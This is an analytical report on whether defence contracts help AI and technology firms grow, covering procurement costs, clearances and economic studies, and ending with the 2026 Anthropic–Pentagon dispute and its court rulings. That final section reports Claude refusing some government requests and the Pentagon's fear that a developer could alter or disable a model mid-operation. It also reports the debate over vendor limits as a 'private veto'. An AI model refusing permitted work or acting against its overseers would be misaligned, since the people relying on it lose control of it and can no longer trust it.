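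When soldiers tested the headset in the field in 2022, many reported headaches, eyestrain and nausea, and some complained that light from the display could give away their position at night. Congress then provided $40 million to improve the design instead of the $400 million the Army had requested to buy more headsets. Microsoft produced a new version, but in February 2025 Microsoft and Anduril announced that Anduril would take over the programme and Microsoft would supply its cloud computing. Anduril's prototype uses Lattice to warn soldiers of airborne threats.

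Microsoft's military headset failed even though the company had plenty of money, a working commercial product and a customer that wanted it. A headset that an engineer wears for an hour at a desk is a different product from one that an infantryman wears all night in the rain. AI and software companies can more plausibly sell the military roughly what they sell everyone else when the product is a chatbot or cloud storage than when it is equipment that soldiers carry.

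The contract would not have changed Microsoft's growth much even if the headset had worked. The full $21.9 billion over ten years would have averaged $2.2 billion a year. Microsoft's revenue in fiscal 2021 was $168 billion, so reaching that level would have added a one-time 1.3 percentage points to its growth. The same $2.2 billion a year would be more than twice Anduril's entire Pentagon business in fiscal 2025.

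Microsoft stopped making HoloLens in 2024, so the military contract did not save the commercial product either. According to Reason, Luckey told the journalist Sharon Weinberger that all soldiers would wear augmented-reality headsets before consumers did. If he is right, the military may be a good first market for a company that designs for it from the start.

### Drone makers that gave up on deliveries

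The venture investor Clayton Williams says his drone companies once hoped to deliver for Walmart but now get 90 percent of their revenue from the military. Other drone makers have made a similar change. Skydio, a Californian company, first sold drones that followed their owners and filmed them, but in 2023 it stopped selling to consumers to concentrate on businesses and governments. The Chinese company DJI dominated the consumer market, while American law increasingly kept Chinese drones out of the military market.

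These companies fit the saturation story better than Google does. They needed another market because their first one had not appeared or a rival had taken it, and the military wanted something close to what they already made, such as a drone that could carry a camera or a small bomb instead of a parcel.

However, a company that gets 90 percent of its revenue from the military has not necessarily grown. Suppose a drone maker earned $10 million a year from civilian customers, lost nearly all of them, and now earns $9 million from the Army and $1 million from everyone else. Its total revenue is still $10 million.

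### Military research money and private research

Individual cases cannot show what would have happened without the government's money, so economists try to estimate this by comparing many firms or industries. The study that supporters of defence work cite most often is about research spending. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, writing in the Review of Economics and Statistics in 2025, studied industries across the rich countries of the OECD and individual French firms to find out whether government research money replaces companies' own spending or leads them to spend more.

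Governments may fund research in industries that are already doing well, so simply comparing industries would mislead. The economists therefore used changes in defence research budgets, which depend largely on wars and politics and much less on how an industry is doing. They found that when government-funded research in an industry rises by 10 percent, privately funded research rises by 5 to 6 percent. Dubach cites the study as the main argument against his own position, including its estimate that defence spending raises private research in the United States by $85 billion.

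In an industry where the government funds $2 billion of research and companies fund $10 billion, another $200 million from the government would lead companies to spend $500 million to $600 million more. An effect this large is good evidence that military money does not merely replace private money.

The result does not apply to a company that pays for nearly all its own research. Suppose a technology giant spends $50 billion a year on research and receives $50 million from the government. A 10 percent rise in government funding is $5 million. Applying the study's percentage would mean that this $5 million caused the company to spend another $2.5 billion, which is implausible. The estimate describes industries in which the government funds a substantial part of research, such as aerospace, and is a poor guide to Alphabet or Meta.

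Research spending is not revenue either, and the company that does the research may not be the one that gains. Dubach gives the example of Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, which put many of its staff on government contracts during the Cold War. A 1956 antitrust settlement forced AT&T to license its transistor patents without charge, and Texas Instruments and Fairchild built a semiconductor industry on them. He points out that nobody will force an AI developer to share what it learns on classified work. That is bad for the wider economy, but the developer might gain if it can use any of the knowledge in its commercial products.

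### Government data and Chinese facial recognition

Contracts can give a company data, which can be more useful to it than money. In *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied Chinese companies that make facial-recognition software and sell it to local police. The police often have far more video than any private company could collect, and a firm that works for them can train its software on that video.

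The economists compared contracts that gave firms access to a lot of data with contracts that gave them little, using the number of surveillance cameras the local police had to estimate how much data came with each. They counted the software products each firm released before and after its contract. Firms with data-rich contracts went on to produce substantially more software for commercial customers as well as for the government. Firms with data-poor contracts also had a government customer and its money, so the difference suggests that access to data led firms to produce more software.

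This is the strongest statistical evidence that selling to a state can make an AI company grow in its other markets. The effect does not obviously depend on the company being small, but it does depend on the company getting data that is scarce, useful for commercial products and reusable outside the contract. Faces filmed by a street camera look much like faces filmed in a shop, but the Pentagon's records of missile launches have fewer commercial uses, and an AI developer generally cannot take classified data out of a classified network to train the model it sells to banks.

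American AI developers also have other sources of data. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users and probably learns more about what customers want from them than from the Army. The result is more relevant to a small company in a field where the government holds most of the data, such as satellite image analysis.

### Air Force awards to small companies

The closest American study, *Opening up Military Innovation* by Sabrina Howell, Jason Rathje, John Van Reenen and Jun Wong, examines Air Force awards under a federal programme that gives research money to small businesses. The Air Force traditionally described the technology it wanted and invited companies to propose ways of making it. In 2018 it also began holding open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might use.

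Judges scored the applications, and the economists compared companies that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, so any later difference is probably due to the award. Companies that won open competitions became more likely to raise venture capital and win other military contracts, and they produced more new technology. Companies that won traditional awards saw none of these benefits but became more likely to win further awards from the same programme.

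A first military contract can help a start-up grow, but only if it leaves the company free to make something other customers also want. The traditional winners resemble the firms Dubach worries about, which get better only at winning awards.

None of this applies to the technology giants, which are too big to enter the programme. An award that small would not show in their accounts, and they do not need the Air Force to introduce them to investors. Anthropic and OpenAI are also far past the stage the study covers.

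The study does help explain Palantir and Anduril. Palantir took money from the intelligence agencies' investment arm very early, and Anduril sold towers to border agents within about a year of its founding. Both had products they could adapt for other buyers, much like the winners of the open competitions.

### Companies that depend on the government

The evidence on companies that come to rely on government customers is less encouraging. American listed companies must disclose any customer that supplies 10 percent or more of their sales. In a working paper called *Mini West Virginias*, Lauren Cohen and Christopher Malloy used these disclosures to identify companies with the government as a major customer. Those companies invested less in equipment and research than others did, and their sales grew more slowly.

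Selling to the government might not have caused the slow growth, because a company with poor commercial prospects has more reason to look for government work and would probably have grown slowly anyway. Even so, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that government customers are a reliable source of growth.

Palantir looks like an exception, since its sales have grown faster than almost any other company's and about half of them are to governments. Its research spending fits the pattern a little better. It rose by 10 percent in 2025, from $508 million to $558 million, while revenue rose by 56 percent, so research fell from 17.7 percent of revenue to 12.5 percent. Part of this gap comes from paying staff in shares. Excluding that cost, research spending rose by 23 percent, still less than half as fast as revenue.

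The large platforms' government sales are far below 10 percent of revenue, the point at which Cohen and Malloy's findings would apply to them. Alphabet would need $51 billion a year in government sales to reach it, more than Lockheed Martin sells to the Pentagon, and OpenAI would need about $4 billion. A small drone maker can reach 10 percent with its first contract, and a company like those in Williams's portfolio gets 90 percent of its revenue from government sales.

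### Government customers in the 2008 crisis

Stability is a better-supported benefit of government contracts than growth. Jim Goldman (2020), in *Government as Customer of Last Resort*, studied the 2008 financial crisis, when banks cut lending and companies cut back. He used records of federal contracts to compare companies that sold to the government with similar companies that did not. The suppliers kept up their investment better, and the benefit was greatest for those that had trouble borrowing.

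That second finding matters most for technology firms. A government contract helped a company by continuing to bring in money and by reassuring lenders that the money would keep coming. A company that could already borrow cheaply gained less from either effect. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes in a single quarter of 2026, so it would gain little from reassuring lenders.

Anthropic and OpenAI are better candidates, although they are much larger than most of the companies that Goldman found to benefit. Both depend on continued funding from investors and lenders, and Anthropic has promised to pay about $895 billion for computing and leases. In a crisis like that of 2008, a long government contract might help such a company borrow, even if the contract itself covered few of the company's bills.

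The 2008 crisis began in housing and banking, however, so Goldman's result would apply less well to a slump caused by disappointment with AI itself.

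## What does military work cost a technology firm?

A government contract can steady a company in a crisis, but the government is an expensive customer to serve. The invented developer Larkspur had $25 million a year in extra costs, mostly for security, and real companies face the same kind of costs. They also spend years on selling, build prototypes that lead to no further work, and sometimes end up in conflict with their own employees.

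### Eight months to clear an engineer

Anyone who works with classified information needs a government security clearance. Dubach's average of 243 days is for a contractor's employee getting a Top Secret clearance for the first time. The careers site ClearanceJobs breaks the wait into 20 days to open the case, 97 to investigate the applicant and 126 to reach a decision. A first clearance at the lower Secret level takes 197 days.

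The government used to publish a lower number, the average for the fastest 90 percent of cases. By that measure, a first Top Secret clearance took 205 days and a Secret one 92, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review*, which covers the whole government, not only contractors. Neither measure is exact. When GAO, which audits the government for Congress, checked data on how long clearances took, it found 86 percent of them inaccurate, a third by 20 percent or more. Agencies say they have since corrected their method.

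Dubach puts the average pay of cleared workers at $119,131 in 2025. At that rate, paying someone with nothing to do for 243 days would cost about $79,000, or $4 million for a team of fifty. The real cost is usually lower, because a large company can give new hires commercial work while they wait. The Performance Accountability Council estimates in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* that about 80 percent of people going through vetting can start their jobs after a preliminary check. But only about half of agencies supplied data for that estimate, and people who have started may still lack access to the secret files they need for the job.

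The shortage of people who already have clearances is harder to get round. Dubach counts about 4.2 million holders, 2.5 percent of the labour force, and at least 500,000 unfilled jobs that require a clearance. Many holders are soldiers or civil servants. ClearanceJobs reports that the government's continuous vetting system covers about 984,000 contractor employees, a quarter of the people in it. A developer hiring cleared staff from other companies therefore has roughly a million people to choose from, and presumably few of them know how to run a large language model.

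### A second copy of the product

Classified networks do not connect to the public internet, so soldiers using them cannot send questions to a developer's ordinary data centres. The developer has to put a copy of its model on computers inside the network, in buildings that meet the government's security rules, with cleared staff to run it. When the developer releases a better model, a bank can use it the same day, but someone has to move it onto the classified network and security officials have to approve it.

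Anthropic's models were the first to run on classified military networks, according to Toh and Mullins, and the Pentagon has also certified xAI's model, Grok, for classified systems. It is harder to find out what this work costs the firms, and even Dubach, who emphasises these costs, gives no figure for them.

A developer can avoid part of the cost by using a partner's network, as Anthropic did with Palantir's and Amazon's. The partner then presumably takes a share of the money and keeps the closer relationship with the customer.

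### The valley of death

Defence companies talk about a "valley of death" between a prototype that the military likes and a purchase large enough to sustain the company. The best figures come from the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Its then director, Doug Beck, told the House Armed Services Committee that it received 2,436 proposals in fiscal 2024 and signed 81 prototype contracts worth a total of $403.8 million. That is a success rate of 3.3 percent and an average of about $5 million per contract.

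GAO reported that 51 percent of these prototypes completed by 2023 had moved into production, and Beck put the rate at 56 percent a year later. If these rates hold, about one proposal in 54 leads to production. The other 53 companies have paid for a proposal, and some for a prototype, with nothing to sell at the end. Anthropic takes in $5 million in about 40 minutes, so it would lose little from a failed prototype except its engineers' time, but a start-up with a year of cash left might not survive one.

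A firm whose product has reached production can still lose its military sales, because the military may buy from one year to the next without any plan to continue. Brian Katz's essay for the think tank CNAS, *From Innovation Ecosystem to Industrial Base* (2026), describes a further gap between yearly purchases worth tens of millions of dollars and a program of record worth $100 million or more. A command that likes a product it has tried rarely controls the long-term budget. The office that controls it would have to take the money from another programme, whose contractor will object. As the decision moves up towards Congress, more people can block it and fewer of them are accountable for the result. Katz works for Vannevar, a defence start-up that needs to cross this gap itself.

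Nobody knows how many prototypes reach production, because the Pentagon does not track those that move on to a standard contract. In fiscal 2024 it obligated more than $16 billion for prototypes through other transaction agreements and $2 billion for production through them, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). The ratio of these sums is not a success rate, because the production figure leaves out standard contracts, which ten of the 18 weapon programmes that GAO examined planned to use after prototyping.

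Winning a production contract can also end badly. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that nearly 10,000 of the Army headsets that began as a Microsoft project are going into storage.

Most newcomers do not last long. Bresler and Bresler (2026), in *Is the Military Attracting New Companies?*, followed every company that first sold to the Pentagon between fiscal 2015 and 2024 and found that more than 43 percent had stopped selling to it within about a year. That figure overstates the problem for technology firms, since about 15 percent of the single-year sellers were hotels where military travellers had stayed.

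Their other headline finding, that 83 percent of new suppliers were "traditional" and not innovative, needs more careful interpretation. They scored each company out of ten and gave most of the points for research grants, research contracts and prototype agreements. A large software company that sold its ordinary product under an ordinary contract would count as traditional, because it would get only two points, one for a commercial product and one for software.

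### A buyer that can ask to see the books

A company that sells advertising has millions of buyers, and none of them can dictate terms. A missile maker has less bargaining power, because the Pentagon is by far the largest buyer of weapons in the country and the company needs the government's permission to sell abroad. An AI developer is in a stronger position than the missile maker, because it can sell the same computing to a bank if the Army offers too little.

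When one buyer faces one seller, there is often no market price to go by. The Truthful Cost or Pricing Data Act, still often called TINA after its old name, therefore requires a company that negotiates a large contract without competition to hand over its cost data and certify that they are accurate, complete and current. If the company tells the Army that a part costs $5 million when it has already agreed to buy the part for $4 million, the Army can later take back the $1 million with interest, and the company may face a fraud case. Commercial products are generally exempt, as are contracts whose price was set by competition.

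Congress has narrowed this requirement. For contracts signed after June 30, 2026, it starts at a threshold of $10 million, up from $2.5 million, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026). Older contracts keep the lower threshold, so a company may have to follow both for years. Below $10 million, officials can still ask for other evidence that a price is fair.

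Cost-based pricing suits AI badly. If Larkspur's price had to be based on its costs, the company and the Army would have to agree on how much of the model's $2 billion training cost the Army should pay. A commercial price avoids that argument.

The law that raised the threshold also frees "nontraditional" contractors from certification. They no longer have to follow the government's rules on which expenses it will pay for, or its requirements for accounting systems, according to the law firm McCarter & English's *A Field Guide To NDC Status* (2026). The rules on expenses run to about 75 pages. Other laws still limit some expenses, such as alcohol, according to the procurement lawyer Dan Ramish in Federal News Network's *A sweeping NDAA change could strip away decades of cost rules* (2025).

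A "nontraditional" contractor is any company, new or established, that has not worked in the past year on a contract subject to the full Cost Accounting Standards, the government's bookkeeping rules for contractors. More than 90 percent of contractors qualify, according to *Keeping Score on Procurement Reform* (Hart, 2026). GAO counts Microsoft as one, although the Pentagon obligated $1.7 billion to it through other transaction agreements between fiscal 2021 and 2024. The exemption could therefore help the technology giants as much as start-ups, once officials apply it. In June 2026, McCarter & English found that the Pentagon's procurement rules had not been updated to reflect the change and that contracting officers were largely unaware of it.

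### Ten cents on the dollar, or thirty-five

Large arms makers earn about a third as much profit per dollar of sales as the technology firms that might take up defence work, according to the companies' financial accounts.

| Company or division | Main business | Operating margin | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | Weapons | 10% | 2024 |
| General Dynamics | Ships, vehicles, business jets | 10% | 2024 |
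| Palantir | Software | 32% | 2025 |
| Meta, before its legal settlement | Advertising | 35% | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Google Cloud | Computing and AI | 36% | Third quarter of 2026 |

A billion dollars of sales would yield about $100 million in profit at Lockheed Martin's margin and $350 million at Meta's. But Palantir gets about half its revenue from governments, and its margin on that half is almost the same as on the rest. This suggests that thin margins come from building weapons to order at prices tied to cost, rather than from selling to the military. A developer that sells the Pentagon its commercial model at a commercial price could hope for a margin closer to Palantir's. It should expect a lower one if it agrees to build something only the military wants.

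The comparison is also a little unfair to the arms makers, because their return on their own capital can be much higher than their margin on sales, as Boeing's was in Baran and Sweezy's example.

### The November 2025 overhaul

Many of these costs come from the Pentagon's own rules, which it is changing. On November 7, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an overhaul of how the Pentagon buys weapons and technology. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* puts groups of related programmes under "portfolio acquisition executives", who can move money and adjust what a system must do. If that works, the official who likes a product could also pay for it, which would remove one of the obstacles Katz describes. The strategy also includes plans to use commercial standards and make it easier to move from research to programs of record, according to Crowell & Moring's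 *Highlighting Key Takeaways from the Pentagon Acquisition Transformation Strategy*.

It is too early to say whether any of this has lowered companies' costs. GAO wrote in June 2026 that it could not yet see tangible results. A month later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the average time for a major programme to deliver a capability had risen to more than 12 years, and that the Pentagon had struggled to carry out earlier reforms with the same aim. That average covers the costliest weapons, so it is a poor guide to how long buying a chatbot would take.

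According to Hart, commercial products and services made up 19 percent of Pentagon contract spending in fiscal 2025, and between 16 and 20 percent in every year since 2012 except two pandemic years. The five primes kept receiving about one dollar in three. Her data end in September 2025, five weeks before Hegseth's order, so they provide a baseline but not evidence that the order has failed. Hart works at Palantir, which would gain from more commercial buying.

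Change will be slow even if officials try hard, because only about $100 billion of the $490 billion in her 2025 data went to new purchases. The rest continued work already under way. To raise the commercial share of the total from 19 to 24 percent in one year, the Pentagon would have had to make 63 percent of its new purchases commercial, rather than 38.5 percent. Officials do not seem to be trying that hard. An executive order of April 2025 required them to seek approval for purchases outside the commercial rules, but reviewers denied fewer than 1 percent of the requests.

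Getting a first contract seems to have become easier. Obligations through other transaction agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. But Pentagon officials told GAO that they return to standard contracts for production partly to see contractors' costs and avoid overpaying. A company that avoids the cost rules on its prototype may face them when large orders arrive, unless the new exemption covers it.

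Start-ups have gained ground too, though less than the usual figure suggests. Katz writes that their share of Pentagon contract obligations rose from 0.6 percent to 1.3 percent in a year. A Reuters report in The Financial Express, *Silicon Valley-backed defense firms face growing pains after hot streak*, gives the same percentages as shares of contracts to defence firms only, with 92 percent going to the big primes. If the primes receive a third of all Pentagon contract money, as Hart found, the start-ups' share of the total is about half of 1 percent. Trae Stephens, Anduril's chairman, told Reuters that the Pentagon would not create ten new primes because "there's not enough money to go around."

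### Google, Microsoft and their own staff

In 2018 Google employees learned, partly from news reports, that their company was working on Project Maven. Thousands objected and some resigned. Their open letter, quoted in In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." Google announced that it would not renew the contract, which Palantir took over, and published limits on its weapons work.

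The withdrawal cost Google very little revenue. Maven is now worth about $260 million a year to Palantir, which would be 0.05 percent of Alphabet's sales. Google did give up an early lead in what became the military's best-known AI system. It later changed its mind about the work. In February 2025 it dropped the pledge in its AI principles not to build weapons, according to Dubach, and that July it agreed to build prototypes for the Pentagon.

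Employers have since become less tolerant of protest. Google fired several employees in 2024 for protesting against its work with the Israeli military, according to *'Better put some chips down or you're going to miss out'* (Gordon, 2025). Hossam Nasr, a Microsoft engineer who helped start the group No Azure for Apartheid, organised a vigil for Palestinians on the company's campus in October 2024. He says Microsoft dismissed him by telephone the next day.

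In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and protesters staged a sit-in in the office of the company's president. In September Microsoft cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services, though it kept other Israeli government business. The protests contributed to that decision, but the news report probably mattered at least as much, since it gave Microsoft evidence that a customer was breaking its terms.

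Similar results are hard to find for the American military. In These Times reported in July 2026 that organising among technology workers had grown significantly since 2023 but still involved a small fraction of them. Toh and Mullins write that the Pentagon signed agreements with several AI developers in 2026 that appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. Megan Milam, who handles government relations for Anduril, said in 2025 that her company had gone from the most controversial in technology to attracting "a lot of enthusiasm".

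Protest could still be costly for an AI developer, because it depends on a small number of people whom its rivals would gladly hire. Stock pay cost OpenAI $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If military work made its staff harder to keep and OpenAI had to raise stock pay by 2 percent, the increase would cost $208 million a year at the third-quarter rate, more than the $200 million ceiling on its whole 2025 prototype agreement with the Pentagon.

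### Customers at home and abroad

Consumers sometimes object too, as some ChatGPT users did after OpenAI's Pentagon deal of February 2026. When Oura, which makes health-tracking rings, announced a larger partnership with the Pentagon in 2025, users complained on social media that the government might get their data. Oura's chief executive called the rumours "totally overblown." Gordon does not report that Oura lost sales.

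There is little evidence from abroad, and it is hard to separate the effect of a supplier's military ties from the effect of its being American. The magazine Republik reported in December 2025 that Swiss army staff had advised against buying Palantir's software because American authorities might gain access to the data. That objection would apply to many American cloud companies, including ones that have never sold to the Pentagon. NATO, however, bought Palantir's Maven Smart System in 2025. For an allied military, Palantir's work for the Pentagon is a reason to buy, since both can then use the same system.

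Foreign customers accounted for only about one-fifteenth of Palantir's revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026, which is consistent with some resistance abroad. But American companies may simply have adopted AI tools faster, and Palantir's accounts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

A company that sells to the military and buys parts in China can lose its suppliers as well as its customers. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American drone maker that had stopped selling to consumers to focus on government and business customers. Skydio lost its main battery supplier and had to ration batteries to one per drone.

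For the largest platforms, even a mild foreign reaction would cost more than military work brings in. Alphabet earns about half of its revenue, roughly $255 billion a year, outside the United States. Losing one-third of 1 percent of that would cancel out Google's military awards, even at González's figure of $860 million a year, the higher of the two estimates. Alphabet is growing fast enough that a loss that small would not be visible in its results.

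## What did the 2026 break between Anthropic and the Pentagon show?

In 2026 the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and told its other suppliers to stop doing business with the company, while Anthropic's rivals kept their contracts. This is the closest event to a test of what defence business is worth to an AI developer, but the effect is hard to isolate because Anthropic's other sales were growing very fast at the time and a court soon blocked part of the government's action.

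### Agreements worth up to $200 million

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting the company a Top Secret clearance. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners.

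In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic with a ceiling of $200 million. OpenAI's agreement had the same ceiling and length. Google and xAI also agreed to build prototypes that year, and the four companies' work was to cover logistics, intelligence and "warfighting", Biddle reported in the Intercept article *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Spread evenly over the two years, Anthropic's ceiling comes to $100 million a year, about 2 percent of its 2025 revenue.

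Contract papers that The Intercept sued for started an argument about what the Pentagon had wanted from OpenAI. In an updated version of the contract, the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it should rarely turn down a request. A separate paper shows that OpenAI agreed on February 6, 2026, to an updated contract with the same version number. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft and removed it when the company objected.

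The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nobody had marked this one as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation a few hours later. It is still unclear which text OpenAI signed. Even if this version was a rejected draft, it shows what the Pentagon was asking for in the weeks before it broke with Anthropic.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

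In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its limits on how the military could use Claude and to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of the limits, and by January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could pick and attack a target without a person deciding to.

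Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons alone, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On January 9 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. He met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the wording. He said that if it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

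Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Google made a classified deal in April.

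The formal paperwork came after the announcements. On March 2, Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Amodei, signed the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received it on March 4. That morning Michael sent Amodei contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argued that officials who answer to voters should decide how the country fights, and companies should not. Many people who dislike the Pentagon's methods would agree. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, made the argument more carefully than Trump or Hegseth did. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer said that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private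 veto over lawful operations".

This argument gets stronger as the military uses more AI. If each developer set its own rules, a commander would have to know which missions each model's licence allowed. A rule that seemed harmless when the company signed could cause trouble in the middle of an operation.

Michael's memo also raised the practical worry that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. His main example was the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's part in the operation. Michael also said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to the limits.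 If his account of the meeting is accurate, any commander would have reason to worry.

Anthropic suggested that the Venezuela episode was a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to how the military had used Claude there. He also said publicly that the military makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never tried to limit the use of its technology case by case.

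The Pentagon's principle is a good reason to buy from another company, and no judge disputed the department's right to do so. But Hegseth's post would have required an aircraft maker to stop using Claude for its payroll, and the principle is a weaker reason for that.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under the second. The first, a 2010 law, defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Under the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, "any person" can pose the risk, including by acting to "otherwise manipulate" a product.

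The case under the 2010 law went to Judge Rita Lin in California, who suspended the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. Lin found that Anthropic cannot see the military's questions to Claude, and cannot alter a model or shut it down once the military is using it. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before they approve it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin concluded that the government had stopped trusting Anthropic mainly because the company criticised it in public, and that punishing a company for such criticism violates the First Amendment. She also held that Hegseth had no legal power to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

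The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on September 25, by two votes to one. Writing for the majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so Anthropic's good intentions did not matter. The company trains its restrictions into Claude, which had refused government requests more than once. In one incident, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

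Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch. But Anthropic shapes each new version of its AI in training, and he wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". At the hearing in May, he had said that AI would be totally different three months later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

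Lin was describing a model already in use and Katsas the one that will replace it, so both can be right. But every developer shapes its next model, and Anthropic differed from its rivals in refusing the contract term. The majority treated that refusal as the reason for the exclusion. On free speech, Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had acted because of the refusal, not because Anthropic supported more regulation of AI. On this point the two courts disagree about the facts as well as the law.

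Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant to stop deceptive and hostile acts, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms. On the majority's reading, she wrote, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms "or risk being designated a national security threat". If she is right, the ruling also makes defence work riskier for companies that have never quarrelled with the Pentagon. The technology trade group CCIA, which had joined a court brief supporting Anthropic, makes that argument in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

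Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, including one from employees of OpenAI and Google, and only Thayer's supported the government. This shows only that Anthropic had more outside support, and the industry groups among its supporters have an interest in limiting the Pentagon's power over suppliers.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On November 20 Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear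 the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction. For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but contractors can use Claude for everything else.

### How hard was it to replace Claude?

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The Treasury removed it within a week of Trump's order, and a company working for the Food and Drug Administration switched to a competing model.

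The military needed longer to remove Anthropic's products. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days from March 5, until September 1, to do so. On September 25 the Associated Press reported that the appeals ruling allowed the Pentagon "to continue to remove" Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The wording may be loose, but it suggests that the removal was unfinished three weeks after the deadline, which fits Toh and Mullins's report that the military struggled to remove Claude from important systems.

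The delay does not prove that Claude was better than its rivals, because any replacement needs its own security approval and engineers then have to connect it to the tools soldiers use. Contractors had also built Claude into their own products. Katsas wrote that checking every use by every prime contractor would have brought "delay, expense, and uncertainty", and he accepted this as a reason for Hegseth to make a clean break.

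The government's interest in Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, is better evidence that Claude had something rivals lacked. Anthropic announced a programme to use Mythos for cyber defence on April 7, while the Pentagon was still defending the designation in court. Amodei met senior White House officials about it ten days later. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying the model around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cited.

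Being hard to replace gave Anthropic very little bargaining power. If the Pentagon had spent evenly up to the contract's ceiling, the six-month phase-out would have been worth about $50 million to Anthropic.

The break is also evidence against Dubach's argument that a developer becomes dependent on the military once it has paid for clearances and secure systems. Anthropic had waited 18 months for its clearance and made special models, and it still refused the Pentagon's terms. Dubach could reply that Anthropic had already dropped most of its limits to keep the Pentagon as a customer, which is the gradual change he predicts. The military supplied a tiny part of Anthropic's revenue, so his argument has not yet been tested on a developer that depends on that money.

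### What Anthropic said it could lose

Anthropic had far more at risk than its Pentagon agreement. Read literally, Hegseth's post covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell to the Pentagon, and SpaceX, which now rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic. A company that could not buy computing capacity or sell through cloud partners would lose most of its business, whatever it earned from the Army.

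Anthropic told the court in California that the government's actions could cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the Pentagon. It said it might lose hundreds of millions of dollars of expected 2026 revenue in total, or several billion. It also said that more than 100 worried business customers had made inquiries, one customer had paused a $15 million deal, and the dispute was holding up deals worth $80 million.

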